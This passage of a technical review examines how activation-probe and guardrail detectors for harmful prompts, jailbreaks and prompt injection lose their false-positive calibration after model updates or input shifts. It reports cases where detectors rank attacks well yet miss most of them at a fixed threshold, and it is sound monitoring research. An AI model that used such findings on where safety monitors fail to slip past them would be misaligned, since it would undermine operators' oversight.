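| OLMo-2-7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.380, 0.570 | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | Aegis | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.420, 0.570 | 0.000 |
| **Phase 2** | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.738, 0.365 | −0.004 |
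| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.773, 0.839 | −0.001 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.743, 0.697 | −0.004 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | WildGuardMix | 1.17 | 1.18 | 0.732, 0.741 | −0.001 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 3.7 | 0.710, 0.898 | +0.003 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.829, 0.837 | 0.000 |
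| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.831, 0.835 | 0.000 |
| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.825, 0.778 | −0.001 |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.828, 0.814 | 0.000 |

At the 1% target rate, the FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, to 15.12%, was for Mistral-7B on Aegis. That cell's AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's changed by more. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had become stale. The count of ten is somewhat uncertain because in four of those cells the FPR did not double for some divisions of the prompts, but the increases for Mistral and Gemma are far outside that uncertainty.

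The TPR rose in all ten of these cells, as expected when benign and harmful scores move up together. With the second version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the FPR instead fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier value, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. One case doesn't show how common such losses are, but a loss this large would be serious for an operator who relied on the filter.

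#### Results at a looser target rate

At a target rate of 5%, the FPR doubled in five cells, compared with ten at 1%, and it still fell by more than half for Mistral-7B-Instruct. All ten large ratios are smaller at 5% than at 1%, as would happen if benign scores had a thin upper tail. The update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 didn't follow this pattern. It left the FPR almost unchanged at the 1% target but cut it by 30% at the 5% target, so checking only one target rate would have been misleading about the other.

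Smaller ratios don't make a looser threshold safe. Shire and Kim also compared how far the FPR missed its target after each update with how far sampling error had already made it miss on the old model. Of the seven updates they tested on Aegis, two produced a larger miss at a target rate of 1%, and six did at 5%. Sampling error is less than half as large at 5%, which makes a given miss easier to detect, but they conclude that this does not account for the difference, which they leave unexplained.

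#### Which updates move the threshold?

Nine of the ten large increases followed an update that started from a base model. The study can't establish that the step from base model to chat model was the main cause, because its two phases differed in other ways. In Phase 1, Shire and Kim gave both models the raw prompt and averaged the activations over all its tokens. In Phase 2, they put prompts to chat models in each model's own chat format and averaged over the user's message alone. The data and the kind of update also differed. Shire and Kim chose the Phase 2 updates by a rule fixed in advance, but no such rule survives for Phase 1.

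How a probe reads the model can even determine whether the FPR rises or falls. When Shire and Kim repeated Phase 2 with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, the FPR no longer doubled in any cell. The FPR ratio dropped from 5.9 to 0.53 for OLMo-2's step from base model to SFT, and from 1.03 to 0.24 for Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. They also selected the layer again for these probes, so the reading position may not be the only cause. An operator can't look up whether a given release raises or lowers false alarms, because the answer may differ between two reasonable probes.

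In a smaller, more controlled set of experiments, Shire and Kim used LoRA to fine-tune one base model, Mistral-7B v0.1, on different data for the same number of steps. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction data set, the FPR missed its target by a factor of about 1.6, averaged over layers. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety training data set, it missed by a factor of about 10. After 100 steps, the factors were lower, at about 1.4 and 4.6. A second safety data set gave similar results, though some of its conversations contained prompts from the evaluation. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They ran each fine-tune only once, so chance variation between training runs could account for part of the contrast.

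Hardware was not responsible, since running the same Mistral weights on two types of graphics processor changed the FPR by less than 0.3%. The use of linear probes also looks unlikely to be the cause, because the FPR at least doubled in seven of the nine Phase 1 cells with small neural networks, compared with eight with linear probes.

The average over ordinary benign prompts can also understate the effect on difficult ones. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR on WildGuardMix was only 17% higher, but the probes flagged more than twice as many of the harmless XSTest prompts. In the Mistral-7B update from base to instruct, the share of those prompts flagged by probes at layer 16 rose from 5.3% to 48%.

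### A shift and a stretch explain most of the change

If updates moved every benign score by the same amount, an engineer could describe the damage with one number. Shire and Kim tested whether one number is enough or whether the spread of the scores matters as well. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities after it. Their two-moment model takes each old score s(x) and predicts a new one,

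s̃(x) = μ₁ + (s(x) − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀,

then counts the share of predicted scores at or above T. The prediction has the mean and spread of the new scores but keeps the shape of the old distribution. A simpler model sets σ₁/σ₀ to 1, so that scores only shift.

When the threshold is in the tail of the benign scores, a change in their spread can have a large effect on the false-positive rate (FPR). Suppose benign scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is set at 2.326 for a 1% FPR. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the FPR rises to 6.4%. If only the mean had changed, the FPR would be 3.4%.

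Shire and Kim counted a prediction as correct if it came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual FPR ratio. They tested several layers for each update, so this table has more cells than the previous one.

| Cells | Number | Shift and stretch correct | Shift alone correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, FPR moved by more than a factor of 1.5 | 120 | 86% | 27% |
| Phase 2, all cells | 63 | 90% | 73% |
| Phase 2, FPR moved by more than a factor of 1.5 | 22 | 77% | 41% |

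The middle row is the strongest evidence statistically, because Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for it before they had any evaluation scores from Phase 2. It's also the easiest test, because the FPR hardly moved in most of those cells, so a model that predicted no change would have done well. The cells where the FPR did move are more informative. The stretch makes a large difference in those cells, but even with it, the model fails in nearly a quarter of those from Phase 2.

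Shire and Kim's model can explain a change in FPR only after the fact, because it uses the mean and spread of the same scores whose FPR it predicts. They also built a check for operators on the same idea, using separate calibration prompts. *Rankings survive, scales drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission they mention, reports that for probes that predict a vision-language model's errors, further training mostly moves all scores up or down by the same amount. But for Shire and Kim's own harmful-prompt probes, correcting only the mean would often have left the FPR wrong.

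### Realignment keeps the ranking and misses the target

The same paper has the most direct test of whether repairing the ranking also fixes the threshold. Shire and Kim realigned the new model's activations with the old ones, then applied the old probe and the old threshold T. They used two methods to fit the realignment maps, both on the stored benign prompts that had been used to set T.

Let u be the old model's activation vector for a prompt and v the new model's, each with its average over the fitting prompts subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the matrix A that minimizes

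Σ‖u − A·v‖² + λ‖A‖²,

where the sum runs over the prompts. The first term is the error in reproducing the old activations and the second penalizes large entries in A. A larger λ gives a more cautious map. Shire and Kim chose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the map on four fifths of the prompts and tests it on the remaining fifth.

A Procrustes map is also fitted to bring the new vectors close to the old ones, but A must be orthogonal, so it can only rotate or reflect them. This preserves every distance between activation vectors, whereas ridge regression can stretch some directions and shrink others. Both methods add back the old average, which centers the mapped activations on it.

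After realignment with either kind of map, the ranking was intact by Duan's criteria in every case, but the FPR did not always return to its target. The next table shows the number of cases in which the FPR was still off by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Updates | Cases | FPR off target with ridge map | FPR off target with Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Phase 2 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
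| LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 3 |

Shire and Kim had predicted at least six misses out of nine in each combination. The ridge map had at least six in all three sets, but the Procrustes map had that many only in Phase 1 and fewer than six in the other two sets.

In Phase 2, ridge realignment seems to have pushed the FPR off target in about six cases where the model update had left it roughly correct. Judging by the ratios in the table of 18 cells, only three of the nine Phase 2 updates had moved the FPR by more than a factor of 1.5 before any repair. After ridge realignment, the FPR was off target in all nine. The ratios compare the FPR with its value before the update, not with the target, but the two should be close because T was set on the old model.

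#### Why might the ridge map miss?

One possible reason is that regression shrinks the spread of the scores. The probe is linear, so applying it to ridge-mapped activations gives the same score as using ridge regression to predict each prompt's old score from the new activations. Such predictions usually vary less than the quantity they predict. In ordinary least squares, the standard deviation of the predictions on the fitting data is R times that of the original scores, where R is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. The ridge penalty reduces this spread further. Each Mistral-7B activation has 4,096 numbers, but there were only about 1,000 prompts for fitting the map, so the regression needs a substantial penalty.

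The next table shows the worked example from the previous section after such shrinkage, with all scores multiplied by a constant and the threshold kept at 2.326.

| Scores multiplied by | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.983 | 0.49% | 66% |
| 0.7 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |

A map that shrank the scores by only a tenth would halve the FPR and leave the ranking unchanged. This is an illustration, not a result from Shire and Kim. They don't report whether the FPRs after realignment were too high or too low, and shrinkage could only make them too low.

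Their other results on this explanation are mixed. For an earlier round of maps, they predicted that the Procrustes map would keep the spread of the scores within 5% of its old value, while the ridge map would reduce it to between 70% and 95% of that value. That prediction failed, but they also predicted, correctly, that the Procrustes map would bring the FPR closer to its target in at least five of seven updates. When they repeated the comparison across every layer with newer maps and their final probes, the Procrustes map did better in only two of seven. The newer maps were fitted on both harmful and benign prompts, and the ridge version was never clearly worse than no repair at the selected layer. The choice of fitting prompts, or the way the engineer trains the probe, may matter as much as the choice of map.

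The error that remains after the Procrustes map looks simpler. The two-moment model came within a factor of 1.5 of the realigned FPR in every case Shire and Kim tested. Since the map already restores the average activation, most of the remaining error presumably comes from a difference in spread. A rotation preserves the overall spread of the activations but not necessarily their spread along the probe's direction. With the ridge map, the model came that close in all of the LoRA cases but in only 56% of Phase 1 cases and 63% of Phase 2 cases. In the other cases, the upper tail of the benign scores had probably changed shape too.

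#### These probes had not lost their ranking

None of the probes in the realignment test was stale beforehand, so the maps had no lost ranking to restore. The results show that a realigned probe can rank well and still miss its false-positive target, but not how large the miss is when an update badly damages the ranking and realignment then restores it, as happened in Duan's 111 cells. The mathematics gives no reason to expect the FPR to recover by itself in such cases, but the size of the miss has to be measured.

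It's not clear why Duan found so much more damage to the ranking than Shire and Kim did. The median loss of AUROC under LoRA was 0.037 in Duan's cells and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's. The models, tasks and amount of training all differed, and Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens. Shire and Kim say they can't separate the causes. All of their models had open weights and at most 9 billion parameters, so it's uncertain how far their figures apply to the much larger models behind commercial services.

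### Evidence from other studies

The closest match to Shire and Kim's frozen-threshold result is *The base case* (2026), an anonymous conference submission. According to Shire and Kim, it tests probes on successive training stages of two models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with a threshold set for a 5% FPR on the stage where the probe was trained. The rankings held up, but the realised FPR drifted. Updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model. This agrees with the difference between Shire and Kim's two phases and makes it a little more plausible that the kind of update partly explains that difference.

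Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reusing probes, mainly because he judged them by AUROC. He trained probes on four base models, using XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. The successors were the developer's chat model and a distilled model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger R1 model. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, which he had not used for training.

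Tsatsos also counted flags at a threshold of zero, where the probe's estimated probability of "unsafe" is one half. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models. AUROC on OR-Bench never fell by more than 0.015 in the distilled models, and in one it rose by 0.042. Nobody had set that threshold for a target rate, and these benign prompts are unusually difficult, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. On the base models, the probes flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions. Still, most of the changes Shire and Kim found were also increases. Tsatsos recommends that anyone who deploys such a probe recalibrate the threshold and measure its FPR on their own data.

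His geometric measurements help explain how a probe can keep ranking well in a model whose activations have moved. For each model he computed a "safety direction", the average activation for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30° to 35°. The probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the new model, more than the 82% to 86% expected if the rotation had simply weakened the difference the probe measures. The score depends only on movement along the probe's weight vector, so some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect it.

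A detector's false-positive rate can change even when the safety direction rotates by 0°. The direction is the difference between two average activations, so if an update adds the same vector to the activations of every prompt, the addition cancels and the direction stays the same. But every score shifts by that vector's component along the probe's weights, which changes the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

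Some updates change a model much less. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models updated only by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Their activations were almost identical to those of the base models, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.002. He dropped them from the study because running a frozen probe on a nearly unchanged model doesn't test the probe.

Two further studies are closer to the case where an update damages the ranking. *Fighting the drift* (2026), an anonymous submission described by Shire and Kim, follows frozen probes through the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen probes and newly fitted ones appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Realignment without labels closed much of this gap, but sometimes performed worse than the new probe or even the frozen one. Shire and Kim report that the paper uses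 AUROC and the TPR at a 1% FPR as its measures, which again assume that somebody has found the right threshold for the new scores.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares an old threshold with a new one after fine-tuning that compromises a model's safety. The probe's weights stay fixed and only the threshold changes, with a target of 5% FPR on benign prompts. However, the main comparison uses accuracy pooled across 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, which doesn't give the FPR.

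## What happens to a fixed threshold when the inputs change?

When only the inputs change, each prompt keeps its old score, but the mix of benign prompts is different. A small difference in the mix can greatly increase the FPR. If the share of benign prompts scoring above T rises by two percentage points, an FPR of 1% becomes 3%.

New inputs can also damage the ranking, and a new threshold can't repair that. To separate this problem from a misplaced threshold, a study has to measure the AUROC on both the old and the new inputs and find little change. Several of the studies with the largest threshold errors do not report both figures.

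### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 Dolly prompts, aiming for an FPR of 5%, then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat. Four of their detectors use a language model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 stored examples, and the linear probe is a logistic regression trained on the same examples. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces in the model with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, and HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signs of refusal. A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures only how unusual the wording is. The table shows each detector's FPR on ToxicChat with four chat models.

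| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The FPR was above 5% in 19 of these 20 combinations, and in 19 of 20 on WildChat. On a service with a million benign prompts a day, MTK with Mistral would raise 272,000 false alarms a day, when the operator had planned for 50,000.

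A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, and Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could raise the FPR to about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 results in the table are higher than that. To test whether the small calibration set caused the high FPRs, the researchers also set MTK's threshold on subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set. These thresholds gave a lower FPR on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did, so the choice of prompts mattered, not just their number. With Llama-2, the Dolly threshold also gave an FPR close to 5% on other Dolly prompts.

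The immediate cause is that Dolly prompts get lower scores than prompts from real users. This isn't surprising for MTK and the linear probe, because 300 of the 800 benign examples that both detectors use as a reference also come from Dolly. New Dolly prompts therefore resemble what these detectors already treat as benign. But windowed perplexity uses no reference examples, and its FPR was about as far off as the probe's.

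Some real-user prompts treated as benign might be attacks. Removing the WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers made little difference, but WildChat's labels are automatic and subtler errors could remain. Thresholds set on one of the two real-user collections transferred imperfectly to the other, but better than thresholds set on Dolly did. An operator with no traffic of its own would therefore probably do better to set its threshold on prompts from another chatbot's users than on a curated collection.

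These results don't show whether the ranking held, because the paper gives one AUROC for each detector and model, not separate ones for curated and real-user benign prompts. The AUROC against Dolly prompts was presumably higher, since they score lower. MTK and the linear probe ranked attacks well by the single figure, averaging 0.912 to 0.962 and 0.881 to 0.950 across the four models. Windowed perplexity averaged only 0.52 to 0.60, little better than guessing, yet its threshold transferred about as well as the probe's, so a good AUROC evidently doesn't make a threshold more likely to transfer.

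### Setting the threshold on real-user prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues next set the thresholds on about 1,000 benign ToxicChat prompts and measured the FPR on 500 others. MTK's FPR fell from 11.6%–27.2% to 3.2%–5.4%, depending on the model. At a 1% target, the five detectors' FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. With 500 test prompts, each flagged prompt adds 0.2 percentage points, so these rates are about as close to the target as one could expect.

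The new thresholds are higher, so they catch fewer attacks. The linear probe's TPR, averaged over the twelve jailbreak families, fell from 95.4% to 70.5% with Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% with Vicuna. Much of the detection at the Dolly threshold had come from flagging more prompts of every kind.

MTK missed nearly all of some families, even though it ranked them well above most benign prompts. The table gives examples at the 5% target.

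| Model | Attack family | AUROC | TPR | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama-2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 12.4% | 4.8% |

A detector can have a high AUROC on an attack family and still miss most of its attacks, because they can outscore most benign prompts yet fall just short of the threshold. For example, MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA attacks on Llama-2. A slightly lower threshold would have caught all of them, while raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6%.

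The problem extends beyond MTK. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, the TPR was below 20% for at least one sizeable family where the AUROC was at least 0.85. At a 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

MTK's detection also depends heavily on its stored examples. Tehabsim and colleagues drew new sets of examples, kept the test prompts the same, and reset the threshold each time. With Mistral, the TPR for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% across these draws. With Llama-3, replacing 200 of the 800 malicious examples with ones resembling SAA raised the TPR for SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%.

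### From one regulatory domain to another

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* gives the clearest evidence of a threshold failing while the ranking holds. The audit's main detector scores written cases by whether they comply with a rule, in 20 domains including data protection, health privacy and financial regulation. For each domain, the researchers found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that separates compliant cases from violations, and set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. They then applied both, unchanged, to each of the other 19 domains, giving 380 ordered pairs of domains.

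The average AUROC was almost the same across domains as within them, and every pair had an AUROC of at least 0.79. The realised FPR was 5.0% within a domain, but across domains it had a median of 7% and a 95th percentile of 26% to 31%.

#### How a modest median can hide a heavy tail

The median FPR was 7%, but about 19 of the 380 pairs had an FPR of 26% or more. This skew can occur without a few unusual domains, because an FPR of 5% has much more room to rise than to fall.

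If benign scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in every domain, an upward shift of 1 raises the FPR from 5% to 26%, while a downward shift of 1 lowers it only to 0.4%.

If the shift varies from pair to pair, following a normal distribution with mean 0.17 and standard deviation 0.5, the median FPR is 7% and the 95th percentile is 26%, about the same as in the audit. In this invented example, about 35% of pairs have an FPR above 10%, which is twice the target.

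An operator who tested the threshold in one new domain could easily see an FPR near 7% and decide the threshold was good enough. But if the operator then used it in all 19 other domains, on average about one of them would have an FPR of 26% or more. The failures may cluster, since a source domain with unusually low benign scores would give a poor threshold for many others.

Average accuracy also does not show the worst cases. With the threshold midway between the average scores of the two classes, average accuracy fell only from 90.3% within a domain to 88.0% across domains, but accuracy in the worst cases was 55.6%, close to guessing.

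Small samples probably account for some of the tail. The smallest domain had only 16 test pairs of compliant and violating cases, so a single false alarm there adds about six percentage points to the FPR. The researchers also examined 210 domain pairs that were less sensitive to sample size, which is probably why they give the 95th percentile as a range, though both ends of it are high. The audit doesn't give the AUROC for the domain pairs with the highest FPRs. The ranking held well on average, but it may have weakened in some of those pairs.

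#### Ordinary and difficult benign prompts

The same audit ran several detectors at fixed thresholds on three sets of harmless prompts. WildGuard, a language model fine-tuned to screen prompts and responses, flagged 0.3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca and Dolly, 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts and 75.1% of a difficult set from OR-Bench. Its threshold had not been set for a target FPR, and AUROC can't be computed on these sets because they contain no harmful prompts. Even so, the results show that a single FPR means little without a description of the benign prompts used to measure it. If 2% of an operator's benign traffic resembled the OR-Bench prompts and the rest resembled ordinary instructions, WildGuard's overall FPR would be about 1.8%, six times its rate on ordinary instructions.

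### When the old threshold is too strict

New inputs can also lower the FPR but cause the detector to miss attacks. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) scored prompts from the attention values of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They trained the detector on BeaverTails, a collection of safe and harmful prompts, and used 500 safe ones to set a threshold for a 1% FPR.

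On other BeaverTails prompts, the FPR was 1.2%. On WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests, it was 0.2%, and the detector caught only 3% of the harmful prompts. The best threshold for the new data would have caught 25%, so much of the failure came from keeping the old threshold. But 25% is still low, and the AUROC had fallen from 0.985 to 0.850, so the ranking had worsened too.

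The ranking can also get worse while the threshold remains suitable. When Luo and colleagues paraphrased the prompts, the AUROC fell by nearly as much, to 0.858, but the old threshold still caught almost as many harmful prompts as the best threshold would have.

On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful and benign requests, the AUROC was 0.936 for requests in their plain form. But a threshold set on BeaverTails for a 1% FPR blocked none of the harmful requests, because they all scored below it. The threshold for a 5% FPR blocked 55% of them. Luo and colleagues attribute the failure at 1% to a shift in the scale of the scores between the two collections. When they set the threshold on benign JailbreakBench prompts instead, the detector blocked some attacks.

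In a similar case from the compliance audit, Qwen3Guard-Gen, a model trained to recognize unsafe content, ranked regulatory violations fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89 or 0.91 depending on how it received the case. At its original threshold, it flagged 0.2% of compliant cases but only 8% of violations. Choosing a new threshold with ten labelled pairs raised its F1 score, which combines precision and the TPR, from 0.16 to 0.77. This is a harder test than most operators would face, because the task had changed as well as the benign cases.

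### Would a stricter threshold on the source be enough?

An operator who expects more false alarms on new inputs might set a stricter threshold in advance. Two studies provide a demanding test of this idea because no benign item in either study's calibration data scored above the threshold.

#### Phishing email

*CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) studied phishing detectors for organisations that have no labelled legitimate mail of their own, often because of privacy rules. Such organisations usually set their thresholds on public mail. The researchers did this for classifiers based on word frequencies and on embeddings, using older public mail and a target FPR of 1%. On DataPhish 2025, a recent collection of emails by people and language models, the FPR was 20.2% to 22.9%. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms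 instead of 100. Across three calibration sources, the FPR was 9 to 94 times its target.

Hakim and colleagues then raised the threshold above the score of every legitimate email in the validation data, and the FPR on the new mail was still 8.9%. They report that the ranking was intact, since the same classifiers separated phishing from legitimate mail well when the threshold was set on the new mail. They attribute the high FPR to the change in legitimate mail. When language models rewrote the phishing emails but the distribution of legitimate mail stayed the same, no detector's FPR rose much above its target, as expected, since the FPR depends only on benign items.

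A rough calculation shows how strict the source threshold would have to be. Suppose the scores of legitimate mail are normally distributed with the same spread in both collections. If a threshold set for a 1% FPR gives 20.2% on the new collection, the new scores are about 1.5 standard deviations higher on average. The threshold has to rise by the same amount to bring the FPR back to 1%, and only about one legitimate source email in 15,000 would then exceed it. Most calibration sets are too small to locate such a threshold. The operator also can't tell from the source data how far the new scores will move, and so can't know how strict to make the threshold.

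Hakim and colleagues propose changing the score instead. Their detector, CyberCane, compares an email with known phishing emails and applies some fixed rules, so legitimate mail affects only the threshold. They expected this to help because one phishing campaign reaches many organisations, while legitimate mail differs between them. On the new mail, the detector had an FPR of 5.4% and a TPR of 86.4%. This FPR is a large improvement on the trained classifiers but still more than five times the target.

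#### Replies that quote their sources

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that handle email. The guardrail flags a reply whose text overlaps too much with the records the agent retrieved, because high overlap may mean the agent is passing on malicious instructions. Legitimate replies can overlap too, for instance when the user asks for a quotation.

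Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models and set a separate threshold for each model. The rule allowed at most three false alarms (1.6%), but there were none because the four highest scores were tied. The guardrail then flagged 15 of 192 new legitimate replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). The new replies covered the same four kinds of task but used different request templates and record formats. In an earlier experiment, where the calibration and test replies shared their templates, the calibrated thresholds produced no false alarms. Templates and record formats changed together, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

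This guardrail ranked replies poorly. The AUROC for harmful against legitimate replies was 0.64 for the first model and undefined for the second, because none of the second model's outputs passed on the instructions effectively. The study is good evidence that a threshold with no false alarms on one set of templates can produce many on another, but it doesn't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the poor ranking. The stricter threshold also caught only one of the first model's 19 harmful outputs, compared with 11 at the guardrail's default setting.

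### The results side by side

Of the studies in the table, the compliance audit gives the most complete evidence that the ranking held while the threshold missed its target. The phishing study reports larger misses and describes the ranking as intact. The table marks studies that give only one AUROC for both conditions.

| Study | What shifted | AUROC before and after | Target rate | Realised FPR |
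|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK | Curated prompts to real-user prompts | One figure per model, 0.912 to 0.962 | 5% | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Tehabsim and colleagues, linear probe | Curated prompts to real-user prompts | One figure per model, 0.881 to 0.950 | 5% | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* | One regulatory domain to another | 0.952, 0.943 | 5% | Median 7%; 95th percentile 26% to 31% |
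| Luo and colleagues | BeaverTails to WildJailbreak | 0.985, 0.850 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Xiao, first model | Request templates and record formats | 0.64 after the shift | Under 2% | 7.8% |
| Xiao, second model | Request templates and record formats | Undefined | Under 2% | 35.9% |
| Hakim and colleagues, trained classifiers | Older public mail to recent mail | Ranking described as intact | 1% | 20.2% to 22.9% |
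| Hakim and colleagues, strictest threshold | Older public mail to recent mail | Ranking described as intact | No false alarms in validation | 8.9% |

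## How can an operator tell that the threshold no longer holds?

The most direct check is to score known benign items under target conditions and count those above T. After a model update, the operator can reuse the calibration set, because its prompts are still benign and only their scores have changed. Shire and Kim recommend doing this after every update. The operator needs the original prompts, not just their old scores.

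Reusing the calibration set can't show that the threshold has failed when only the inputs have changed, because the number of calibration items above the threshold stays the same however different the new traffic is. In that case, someone has to collect new items from the target and confirm that they are benign.

### How precise is a count?

If 10 of 1,000 new benign items score above T, the measured FPR is 1%, but the true rate could be half that or nearly double. The Wilson interval gives a range for it:

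(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the measured rate, n is the number of benign items and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the range is about 0.5% to 1.8%. The simpler Wald interval, p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable for rare events. If no items score above T, for example, it has zero width, as if the FPR were certainly zero. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against the Wald interval for general use and notes that statisticians often recommend Wilson's.

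| Benign items scored | Items above T | Measured FPR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 9.3% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A sample of 100 items is enough to detect a rise in the FPR from 1% to 15%, the worst that Shire and Kim measured. Confirming that the FPR is within 0.2 percentage points of 1% takes about 9,500 items. A drop to 0.5% is also harder to detect than a rise to 2%, because 5 flags in 1,000 items are still compatible with a true rate of 1%.

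### Chance or shift?

A measured FPR above the target doesn't prove that anything has changed since the operator set T. The operator set T from a sample too, so its true FPR on the source was probably a little above or below the target. Suppose that exactly 10 of 1,000 calibration items scored above T. Even if nothing changes, a second set of 1,000 benign items has about a 5% chance of containing 20 or more above T. If the true FPR were known to be exactly 1%, that chance would be only about 0.3%.

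*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a test that allows for sampling error in both the calibration set and the new benign set. Let the threshold T be the r-th highest of m calibration scores, so that only scores above T are flagged. If no scores tie, the true FPR at T follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whose mean is r/(m + 1). For any given FPR, the number of flags among n new benign items is binomial. Averaging this binomial over the beta distribution gives a beta-binomial, which is the distribution of the flag count if nothing has shifted.

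Gao applied the test to a probe for AI agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools. The probe reads the agent's activations just after it receives such a result and predicts whether the agent will carry out the instructions. A case is benign here if the agent doesn't carry them out. Gao set T at the fifth-highest of 100 benign calibration scores to have 95% confidence that the FPR would be at most 10%. The expected FPR at that threshold is about 5%. The probe flagged 14 of the 75 benign test cases, or 18.7%. The beta-binomial probability of 14 or more flags is about 0.0017.

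Ranking the scores gives the same result. If nothing had changed, calibration and test cases would be randomly mixed in the ranking of all 175 benign scores, and we would expect about ten of the 18 scores above T to come from calibration. Only four did, and the other 14 came from test cases. The chance of four or fewer under random mixing is again 0.0017.

Simpler tests give quite different probabilities. If Gao had treated the FPR at T as exactly 5%, the probability would have been about 0.00002, which greatly overstates the evidence. Using the 10% limit as the expected rate would have given about 0.016, which understates the evidence because he had chosen a stricter threshold.

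The test shows that the difference is too large to be explained by chance, but it does not identify the cause. Gao attributes the difference to a mismatch between the calibration and test cases. In two of his other settings, thresholds set for the same 10% limit kept the realised FPR below it. The rate was 2.0% for a probe that detects high-stakes prompts and 6.4% for one that predicts refusals. The refusal probe was tested on requests that were not in its training data.

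### What counts as one item?

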